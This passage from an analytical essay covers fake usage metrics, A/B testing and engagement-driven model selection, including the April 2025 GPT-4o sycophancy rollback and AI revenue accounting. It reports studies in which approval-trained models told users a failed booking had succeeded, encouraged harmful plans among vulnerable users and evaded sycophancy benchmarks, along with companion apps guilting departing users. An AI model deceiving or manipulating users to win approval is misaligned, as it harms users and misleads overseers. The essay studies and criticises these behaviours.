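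Language models make lifelike accounts much cheaper. Generating 100 comments of 300 tokens each would cost about two cents at the average price in Ramp's 2026 data, not counting the text the model has to read first. By comparison, the cheapest GitHub star costs ten cents. Tests for copied reviews and inactive accounts will therefore probably become less useful. The GitHub data end in December 2024, so they can't show how far this has already happened.

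Lockstep and FRAUDAR's score should hold up better because neither depends on what an account writes. A language model can invent a different personality for each of 1,000 accounts, but they must all still star the same project by Friday if the seller has promised 1,000 stars by then.

### False accusations

Hao He and colleagues note that even if StarScout were 99% precise, about 180 of the 18,617 projects it flagged would be false positives. They named only obviously malicious projects, and they say their evidence isn't enough on its own to justify removing a project. GitHub could check that evidence against private data, such as the internet addresses behind each account.

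The wrong accusations would also be concentrated among projects that are still online, where they do the most harm. If wrongly accused projects vanished at the ordinary rate of 5%, about 175 would remain, or one in ten of the 1,783 accused projects still online. An investor checking an active AI startup against the list would therefore face an error rate of about 10% rather than 1%.

A flag can also be used more gently, as a reason to look more closely. The security company Socket, which worked with the researchers, added a warning to its product for customers whose software depends on a flagged project. Of two million customer software inventories, 283 triggered it.

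### Who could run these tests on assistants

Lockstep detection needs a record of which account acted on which item and when, and few outsiders have one for assistants:

| What the seller inflates | Items that accounts share | Who has the records |
|---|---|---|
| Stars on an AI project | Other projects | Anyone |
| App reviews | Other apps | The store, and outsiders in part |
| App downloads | Other apps | The store |
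| Votes on a comparison site | Pairs of models | The site |
| Sign-ins and messages | Times, devices, prompts | The assistant's developer |

The method applies most directly to downloads. A store's records link accounts to apps just as Facebook's records link users to Pages, so Apple or Google could check whether an assistant's new users also installed the same 20 obscure games in the same weeks. The developer couldn't do this, because it sees only its own app's installs.

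Coordinated sign-ins are harder to detect because everyone who uses an assistant uses the same product, so a developer has to compare accounts on something other than shared Pages or projects. Shared days don't work, since any 50 office workers who open the assistant every weekday have ten days in common within two weeks. Exact times are better, but agents that check their owners' email at eight every morning would act almost simultaneously without any fraud. The developer would need to combine times with devices, internet addresses, payment cards and the wording of prompts. Beutel and colleagues say that CopyCatch can use such details, because it needs only a way to compare two actions.

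Precision would also depend on how common fake accounts are, as it did for the model trained on removed apps. Suppose an assistant has 500 million genuine accounts and 5 million fake ones, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 0.1% of genuine accounts. It would flag 4.5 million fake accounts and 500,000 genuine ones, for a precision of 90%. If there were only 500,000 fakes, precision would fall to 47%.

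Wrong flags matter a lot if the developer suspends every flagged account, but much less if it only wants an accurate user count, because then it needs to know how many accounts are fake rather than which ones. To estimate that number, staff can check a sample of flagged accounts to measure precision, then multiply the number flagged by the precision and divide by the recall. In the first case that gives 5 million × 0.9 / 0.9, or 5 million. The weak point is the recall, which the developer can measure only on fakes it already knows about.

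## When usage numbers decide how models are built

A developer with an accurate user count can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Companies often decide which version of a model to release with an A/B test, which gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. They then release the version that people use more. This choice makes sense if people use an assistant more when it is more valuable to them, if the model caused the difference in use, and if the difference will outlast the test. Each of these assumptions can fail on its own.

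### Usage as a sign of value

The best argument for trusting usage is that people can easily try a rival assistant, so someone who keeps coming back presumably gets something out of it. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users have done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks how often people come back, which it treats as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. Counting return visits instead of minutes at least avoids rewarding slow answers.

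Working towards higher engagement can also fix real faults. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the main goal. Across these versions, wrong refusals of harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5% in a sample of user traffic, and preachy replies became rarer. The focus on engagement doesn't explain all of this improvement, because Meta's annotators also flagged wrong refusals directly.

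The main objection is that people enjoy agreement as well as help. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the model GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for another answer. Then 200 people discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and 198 others got feedback from one on emails they had written:

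| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Agreed with users' stated views | Ratings for respect and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 54.8% | Lower than all other versions |
| None (baseline) | 59.6% | 71.7% | Higher than the accurate version |
| Flatter strongly | 8.7% | 89.5% | No clear difference from baseline |

A developer who chose by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate version and have no reason to prefer the baseline to the strongly flattering version. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed smaller differences in ratings. There was also no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails, so users of the accurate version had no visible benefit to reflect in their ratings.

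*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found less demand for flattery. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund. Before some of the decisions, they talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. They rated the more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

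The two results are compatible if approval peaks near the level of flattery that models already have. Users marked down a model that flattered less than usual in one experiment and a model that flattered more than usual in the other. Selecting for approval would then keep models about as agreeable as they are now. But that level is high, since the baseline in Naveed and Fain's tests agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time.

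The kind of conversation may matter too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI. Asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People may want flattery in conversation and something else when their own money depends on the answer. All three studies measured ratings or choices after short sessions, so they are only indirect evidence about months of use.

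### What fake users do to an A/B test

Random assignment gives the best evidence that a model caused a change in usage. A company that compared September with August would mistake the effect of students returning to university for an effect of the new model, whereas an A/B test includes those students in both groups. Meta typically gave each version to 10% of users and compared the versions over seven days.

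Random assignment doesn't remove fake users, however. It spreads them evenly across both groups. A script that signs in every morning to raise the user count won't react to a better model. If a share $b$ of users ignores the change, and the change has a true effect $\delta$ on everyone else, then

$$\delta_{\text{measured}} = (1-b)\,\delta, \qquad \frac{n_{\text{with fakes}}}{n_{\text{without}}} \approx \frac{1}{(1-b)^2}$$

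where $n$ is the number of users the test needs. The square appears because halving an effect makes it four times as expensive to detect.

Suppose half of an assistant's users return the next day, and a new model raises that share by 2%, from 50% to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 39,000 users in each group. If 20% of the accounts are fake and return at the same rate as people, the gain reads as 1.6% and the company needs about 61,000 users in each group:

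| Share of fake users | A true 2% gain reads as | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1 × |
| 5% | 1.9% | 1.11 × |
| 20% | 1.6% | 1.56 × |
| 50% | 1.0% | 4 × |

A company that doesn't know about the fakes will run the test with 39,000 users per group, and its chance of detecting the improvement will fall from 80% to about 61%. The measured gain shrinks further if the fake accounts return every day, as scripted ones easily can. In that case 60% of all accounts return under the old model, and the same improvement appears as a gain of 1.3%.

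Fake users in an A/B test tend to hide a good model's benefit if they ignore the change being tested, but they can make a useless change look good if they react to it. For example, if the new version works without a login, people who run scrapers may switch to it because it is easier to automate. Suppose 10,000 people in each group use the assistant that week, and the scrapers add 300 cookies to the test group. If the company counts each cookie as a user, it sees a 3% gain even though no more people used the assistant.

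### One person counted as two users

A product change can also raise the count by splitting real people. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, all of whom use the assistant on four days of the week. The new version doesn't require a login, and 500 people in the test group now use it signed in on two of their days and signed out on the other two. The company counts each of them as one account and one cookie:

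| Measure | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the assistant | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Weekly users, as counted | 10,000 | 10,500 | +5% |
| Average daily users, as counted | 5,714 | 5,714 | 0 |
| Active days per counted user | 4 | 3.81 | −4.8% |

Although nobody has changed how often they use the assistant, a company that judges versions by weekly users would release the new one, while a company that judges them by active days per user would reject it. Meta's main measure, which Nie and colleagues call engagement breadth, is a version of active days per user. It is the average share of days on which a user was engaged.

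Their other measure, engagement depth, is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. This average can rise because light users leave. Breadth would fall in that case, which is a good reason to look at both.

Even a well-run test measures only the effect of the whole update. When Meta added image generation on request, breadth rose by 1.7% compared with a text-only version. Some training methods differ by about as much, so a company that releases a new feature and a new model together can't tell which one users liked.

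### What a week can predict

Meta's record is decent evidence that short tests can guide long-term model development. Seven of the eight models it deployed after the public launch in July 2024 beat the previous version in a seven-day test, and overall engagement kept rising for nine months. That growth would have been harder to achieve if every gain had disappeared after a week, although Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the models weren't the only cause. Meta also replaced its model about once a month, so waiting for long-run results would have been impractical.

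Some effects take longer than a week to appear. Suppose a more flattering version of an assistant immediately raises daily users by 2% but causes an extra 1% of them to leave each month. By the end of a seven-day test, only about 0.2% would have left, so the measured gain would be about 1.8%. The gain would be gone after two months. After a year, the company would have almost 10% fewer daily users than if it had kept the old version.

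*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how such losses could happen. Some ChatGPT users decided its feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position. Others lost motivation when they realised their confidence rested on flattery. But some users valued the validation and felt it had helped their mental health. These accounts don't show how many people use an assistant less for this reason, so the 1% in the example is only an assumption.

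A short test can also miss rare harms that occur while it is running. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a group of 39,000 users, that is about 27 people. If a new model raised the number by a fifth, there would be five or six more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To notice the increase, a company would need a far larger test and would have to be looking for those signs.

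### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All three premises were at stake when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems, describes the checks that the update had gone through:

| Check before release | Result |
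|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good |
| A/B tests | The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' impressions, even though it did well on every metric. It released the update, and a week later it called this decision wrong.

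*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. The objections came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily.

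The A/B tests had little chance of catching the problem because OpenAI had also used user approval to train the model. The update added a reward signal, a score that makes some kinds of answers more likely, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company then tested the result partly by whether users liked it. If users give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably also like it in an A/B test, so the test has the same bias as the training.

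The A/B testers liked HH, but many users complained as soon as it was public. This may be because people who each saw a few kind replies enjoyed them, while people comparing screenshots online could see that the model praised everyone. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback didn't remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. But chief executive Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that included GG. GG stayed the default until August, when GPT-5, which flattered less, replaced it. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that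 year. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. It's unclear from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and few can be due to HH, which was available for only a few days.

OpenAI changed both its training and its release process. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to:

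- treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some models before release
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The first of these matters most, because it would have allowed the testers' objection to stop the April update. It works only if someone is willing to use it when the numbers are good.

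### Training models to win approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced more extreme versions of this failure in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to say a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed, because the user couldn't see the error and rated good news more highly. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence if the user wanted to hear that.

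The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Harm like this barely changes average approval, and the change may even look like a success. If approval rises from 50% to 100% among the vulnerable 2% and stays at 50% among everyone else, overall approval rises from 50% to 51%, the same gain the improved model produced in the A/B test with 39,000 users per group.

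Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety data to the training mix didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

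The users in this experiment were themselves language models, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. The results show what training on approval can produce if some users reward harm, but provide little evidence of how many real users do. The experiment also used models from 2024, which are much weaker than current ones. The researchers expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

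El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used competition for an audience instead of individual ratings. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people chose between two messages, and El and Zou trained the models on the messages that the majority preferred. In the variant below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked messages about 1,024 new items per task for harmful content:

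| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make some of the changes sound larger than they are. The 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to three or four extra pitches out of 1,024, and their summary pairs it with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. The result for Qwen's social media posts is more serious, because the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Llama became less likely to spread disinformation on the same task, though every other harm they measured rose for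 both models. Training for an audience usually made the messages somewhat worse, but the size of the effect varied widely.

El and Zou also checked whether real people had the same preferences as the simulated audience. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its win rate in the simulation. A company that tested the model on real customers would therefore have seen a gain, but would have needed a separate check to find the extra false claims.

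### Characters and companions

Companion apps offer conversation for its own sake, so selecting for engagement makes more sense for them than for an assistant. Meta's characters are the best-documented example. Meta couldn't train directly on A/B results, so it trained reward models to predict which replies annotators would find more engaging, then trained the chat model to produce replies those models scored highly.

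One reward model rated replies from the twelfth version of Meta's model above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when 50% to 65% was normal for successful versions. But in an A/B test with real users, breadth of use was almost unchanged and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped around that time. The result is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which selection pushes a metric beyond the range where it was reliable. Meta now aims to keep the reward model's preference rate below 65%.

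The A/B test was useful here because it showed that the reward model had mispredicted how users would respond. An A/B test can't show whether users' judgment of the model is sound, which was the question OpenAI faced with GPT-4o.

Nie and colleagues at Meta also explored training on user reactions, and found biases much like the one OpenAI had found. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when replies tend to be flattering, so a model trained on thumbs learns to flatter. People rarely give one to a clarifying question, so the model also learns to give a long answer instead of asking what the user meant. The researchers decided to use these signals only to help rank training examples.

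Training for engaging conversation coincided with weaker results in maths and programming. The seventh version, the last before public release, scored 50.5% on a set of hard maths problems and 66.6% on a set of programming tasks. The Llama model that Meta used for comparison scored 68.0% and 86.0%. Meta had mixed in general training data to limit such losses. A company might accept them in an entertainment product, but anyone who chose a general assistant by engagement alone wouldn't see them.

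Some companion apps also use tactics that are hard to defend even as entertainment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how apps replied when a user said goodbye after a brief exchange. Excluding Flourish, a wellness app, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or afraid of missing out. Flourish produced none, so companion apps can avoid this behaviour. The comparison doesn't show whether the other companies trained for it, wrote it into the characters' instructions or failed to stop it.

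Chat logs suggest why such behaviour might survive selection. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people who had often exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These messages may not be what lengthens conversations, since people who are already attached may both talk for longer and turn to romance. But if they are, a developer who selects for long conversations will also select for such messages.

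Outsiders may be able to work out what a companion chatbot is selected for. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that best explains observed behaviour, to real transcripts of companion chatbots talking to vulnerable users. It also examines whether the chatbots' responses change as a user keeps returning. Such methods can reveal a consistent priority in a chatbot's behaviour that conflicts with the company's stated aims, but they can't show what the company intended.

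### Wrong numbers and wrong goals

A false count and a true count that rewards a worse model can both lead a developer to release the wrong version, but they need different remedies:

| | False count | True count, worse model |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Fake or duplicated users distort the result | Real people use the worse model more |
| Example | Scrapers move to the version without a login | The GPT-4o update |
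| Does exact counting fix it? | Yes | No |
| What the developer can do | Filter fakes, count people consistently | Measure quality separately, allow vetoes |

Filtering fake accounts out of an A/B test can bias the result. If a detector flags accounts that send unusually many messages, and the new model encourages people to send more, the detector will remove more real users from the test group than from the control group. It is safer to exclude accounts based on their behaviour before the test began. A company that can estimate the share of fakes, $b$, but can't identify them can divide the measured effect by $1-b$, although it still needs the larger sample. To avoid counting one person twice, it can run the comparison only on signed-in accounts, but it will then learn nothing about signed-out visitors.

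Removing fake usage doesn't help when people really do use a model more because it flatters them. It can even make developers more likely to choose such a model. If it raises the chance of detection from 61% to 80% for a 2% gain, it does so whether the gain comes from better answers or from flattery.

To catch a worse model, a developer has to measure something other than usage, such as how often the model gives in when a user insists on a mistake. Naveed and Fain's accuracy test showed differences between versions that users rated about equally. Keeping a small group of users on the old version for six months would show whether the first week's gain lasts. Separately examining how the model behaves with its most dependent users would help detect harms that averages hide. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that general benchmarks are a poor substitute for this.

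The case against vetoes is that they let a few employees overrule many users, whose judgement of what helps them deserves some weight. Some users said that GPT-5 felt colder than its predecessor and that they had lost a friend. Others may have had good reasons to prefer a warmer tone that did them no harm. OpenAI responded by letting people choose a personality, which respects their preferences but also lets those most attached to flattery choose it again.

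A company can also lose users because of a veto. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has since prioritized revenue over user numbers, but a flattering model can also increase subscription sales.

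## Numbers that are harder to fake, audits and the law

A metric tells an investor something only if faking it costs more than the false number is worth. A company gains from faking when

$$G > C + pL$$

where $G$ is what the false number earns, $C$ is the cost of producing it, $p$ is the chance that someone exposes it, and $L$ is the loss if they do.

### What each number costs to fake

The table below estimates $C$ for one quarter, using the 2019 prices given earlier for scripted downloads and paid install offers. The last two rows assume that the company secretly repays the money and loses 10% of it to fees and taxes.

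| Number | Way of faking it | Rough cost | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1m installs | Scripts | $500 | The app store |
| 1m installs | Paid people | $60,000 | The app store |
| 1m weekly users for 13 weeks | Paid people, one task a week | $6.8m | Nobody |
| 1m new accounts active on day 90 | Paid people, one sign-up and one return | $0.9m | Nobody |
| 1m subscribers at $20 a month | Rewards, and repaid fees | $9m | App stores, card companies |
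| $60m of revenue | Money sent in a circle through a partner | $6m | Banks, the partner, tax authorities |

Ninety-day retention is cheap to fake if investors look only at day 90, because hired workers have to come back just once. If investors look at every week in between, faking it costs about as much as faking weekly use.

OpenAI is seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, has 1.2 billion weekly users and earns about $50 billion a year. If investors valued it in strict proportion to users, a million more would add about $1 billion, roughly 150 times the cost of faking them. If they valued it in proportion to revenue, an extra $60 million per quarter would add $6 billion, or 1,000 times the cost of faking it. Investors don't price companies this mechanically, but the gap is large enough that cost alone wouldn't deter a company from faking revenue.

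Revenue is harder to fake than user counts because outsiders also hold records of it. A developer can add a million weekly users at no cost by editing its own database, and no outsider has a second copy to compare. To fake revenue, it needs a partner who keeps quiet and bank records that match.

### OpenAI's move from users to revenue

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's north star. Bloomberg saw the memo and reported it the next day. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman asked employees to consider how a project would affect revenue before pursuing it. He described weekly users as one of the "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue".

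Time-discounted revenue is expected future revenue converted to its value today, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026) explains. If a project brings in $R_t$ in year $t$ and the discount rate is $r$, its value is

$$\sum_t \frac{R_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Suppose one project would earn $100 million in six months and another would earn $130 million in two years. At a discount rate of 10%, they are worth $95 million and $107 million today, so the slower project is worth more. At 20%, they are worth $91 million and $90 million, so the faster one is worth slightly more. The press reports don't include OpenAI's discount rate, but Brockman prefers faster projects. He wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for about six months.

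Brockman made exceptions for long-term work such as drug development, and for keeping OpenAI's reasoning models at the frontier, which he expects to be the main basis of revenue over two years. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him tying revenue to efficiency, because computing power that OpenAI saves can go to work that earns money. He also wrote that a listing would bring more scrutiny of the company's business metrics, and that staff should accept pressures that make for a disciplined business but "resist those which get in the way of the mission".

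OpenAI's free and cheap plans will stay. But *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) notes Brockman's warning that the company will sometimes build a new capability for customers who can pay before offering it to everyone.

The memo went out on the day The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Faisal adds that revenue had barely changed in two months. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising sales were growing fast. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company still plans to increase its weekly users.

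Companies that change metrics usually pick one that makes them look better. OpenAI instead moved from a user count that had just grown by 200 million to a revenue figure that was missing its target, which is some evidence that Brockman meant what he wrote. The evidence is limited because a company about to go public has to publish its revenue anyway.

Brockman is also right about the second step. OpenAI earns about $42 a year for each weekly user, but that average combines the 100 million who pay with the 1.1 billion who don't. When cookies cause OpenAI to count one person twice, the number of users goes up but the number of subscriptions doesn't.

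The weakness is in "time-discounted", which brings in future revenue. Past revenue can be checked against bank records, but a project's future revenue is a forecast, which is easy to inflate and often made by the team that wants to do the project. The six-month horizon helps because OpenAI can compare most forecasts with results fairly soon.

Revenue is also a proxy. OpenAI may earn a little from advertising when a student learns algebra on the free plan, but the amount depends on what advertisers will pay to reach that student, not on how much algebra the student learned. A company that used revenue to compare two versions of a free tutor could choose the one with more room for advertisements.

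### Ways to stretch revenue

Reported revenue can vary with the accounting method. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales, which is 20% for sales through Microsoft's Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Both treatments can be legitimate. Accounting professor Francine McKenna says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on which company really controls the relationship with the customer.

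When Anthropic was on course for more than $65 billion a year in revenue and OpenAI for $40 billion, a source told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%. Anthropic would still have led by about $19 billion to $21 billion.

Annualising has a larger effect. A *run rate* takes revenue from a short recent period and multiplies it up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, then adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Kwok, in *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, calls run-rate definitions slippery. Her column from late May gives Anthropic's first-quarter revenue and its forecast for the second, from which one can calculate several annual figures:

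| Period | Calculation | Annual figure |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4 × $4.8bn | $19bn |
| January to June | 2 × $15.7bn | $31bn |
| April to June | 4 × $10.9bn | $44bn |
| Anthropic's own run rate in late May | Its formula | $47bn |

For a company growing this fast, revenue over the shortest period is the best guide to the near future. Anthropic's run rate was just over $65 billion at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*, and about $71 billion at the end of September, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Its actual third-quarter revenue was consistent with those figures, at about $16.9 billion, or $68 billion a year.

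A short period is also easy to distort. One extra dollar of usage in the last 28 days adds $13 to the run rate. At OpenAI's ratio of valuation to revenue, that would add $325 to a company's value. A company about to raise money therefore has a strong reason to bring sales forward with a discount that expires at the end of the month. Accidents can also inflate the run rate. Willison (2026) cites an Axios report in which an anonymous consultant described a client that forgot to limit employees' use of Claude and spent half a billion dollars in a month. Multiplied by 13, that bill would have been about 14% of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate.

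Ratios can mislead too. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its third-quarter revenue was 86 times that of late 2024. In *Anthropic, First Read*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted that the third quarter was also the first in which the company's revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before.

Smaller AI companies more often quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), which The Information defines as typically the past month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12. The word "recurring" implies that customers will stay, but many AI companies charge by usage, which can stop at any time. The investor Nnamdi Okike told Fortune (2025) that investors had tried to "shoehorn" such income into recurring revenue. Carta's *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments* is stricter, treating usage revenue as real but not recurring.

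*Contracted* ARR also includes deals whose customers haven't started using or paying for the product. The venture firm Bessemer, which described the measure in 2021, said companies should subtract revenue from customers they expect to lose, but some don't. TechCrunch's *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026) cites an investor who described companies whose contracted ARR was 70% above their actual ARR, although much of the difference would never be collected.

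Suppose a customer agrees to pay a startup $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $6 million in the third, but can leave without penalty after twelve months. If the startup announces $6 million of contracted ARR, it is quoting six times what the customer has committed to pay. arnon.dk's *Contracted ARR considered harmful* describes a model by Scott Stevenson in which a startup that repeatedly does this claims about $100 million while earning about $35 million.

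Discounts affect subscriber counts more than revenue. If a company halves the price of its assistant and its number of subscribers rises by 80%, its revenue falls by 10%, and it can choose which change to announce.

Suppliers and customers can also pay each other. In April 2026, Amazon committed to investing another $25 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. About 81% of what OpenAI spent on delivering its products in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors. These payments raise Amazon's and Microsoft's revenue, not the AI developers'. An investor could inflate the developers' revenue by also buying more use of their models than it needed, and the developers' published totals don't separate such purchases. Employees who padded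 their token use to climb workplace rankings also inflated that revenue, though probably only slightly.

A payment swap between companies can be criminal if one records revenue from it without providing the service. Kubient, an American advertising company that sold an AI tool for detecting fake ad traffic, recorded about $1.3 million in revenue from such a swap, though it hadn't done the work. In 2025 a court sentenced its former chief executive, Paul Roberts, to a year and a day in prison.

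### What listed companies must disclose

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on performance metrics in early 2020. It applies to the part of a company's filings in which managers explain the results, and the SEC's examples include daily and monthly active users. The text in the Federal Register (2020) sets out what the SEC generally expects beside such a number:

- a clear definition and the method of calculation
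- the reasons why the number is useful to investors
- how managers use it to run the business.

Companies should also consider whether the number rests on estimates that investors need to know about. If a company changes its method, it should consider disclosing how the new method differs, why it changed, and how the change affects current and earlier figures. It should also consider whether to recalculate the earlier figures. All companies that report the number need internal controls that keep it accurate and consistent.

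Under this guidance, OpenAI could hardly report "our collective 1.2B weekly users" as a listed company without explaining "collective". It would have to consider disclosing which products the total includes, how it treats signed-out visitors, and how much of the rise from 1 billion came from any change in its counting method.

The memo complicates OpenAI's position. The SEC wants investors to see a company "through the eyes of management", so published metrics shouldn't differ materially from those that managers use. OpenAI's managers now use time-discounted revenue, which depends on internal forecasts that few companies would publish. OpenAI might also argue that weekly users no longer matter enough to report, but the SEC's staff may not accept that if executives keep quoting the number. According to JD Supra, when News Corp mentioned measures such as unique users in its earnings calls,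 the staff asked it to discuss them in its filings or explain why not. News Corp agreed to revise its future filings.

In its guidance, the SEC says it "would generally expect" these disclosures, which leaves companies room for judgement. SpaceX, for example, gave a count of Grok users without explaining it. The SEC doesn't check the numbers itself, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate. Accountants audit a company's financial statements, which normally don't include user counts. Private companies don't have to file at all, though laws against fraud cover what they tell investors.

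Facebook disclosed an estimate that 11% of its accounts were duplicates. Staff based the estimate on a review of a limited sample of accounts, and the company warned that it involved significant judgement. Facebook's owner, Meta, now reports people instead of accounts, using a model to work out which accounts on its different apps belong to the same person.

In April 2022 Twitter corrected its count of daily users. Since 2019 it had let people link several accounts, and whenever someone used one of them, Twitter counted all of them as active. The correction lowered the figure for the last quarter of 2021 from 216.6 million to 214.7 million. The error was under 1%, but the same mistake could be far larger for an assistant whose users each run several agents.

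### Companies that invented users

| | Frank | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Help with student financial aid | Group messaging and events |
| Claimed users | 4.25 million | 20 million a month |
| Actual users | Fewer than 300,000 | About 1 million, if 95% were bots |
| Money at stake | $175m purchase by JPMorgan | About $170m from investors |
| Outcome | Founder sentenced to 85 months | Company closed; SEC sued founder |

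JPMorgan bought Frank in 2021 to reach students. According to prosecutors, Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, had defined a user as someone with an account and contact details, so website visitors didn't count. When the bank asked for proof, Javice cited privacy and resisted sharing the customer list. She then paid a data science professor $18,000 to generate an artificial one. An outside firm checked the number of entries on the list but not whether the people existed.

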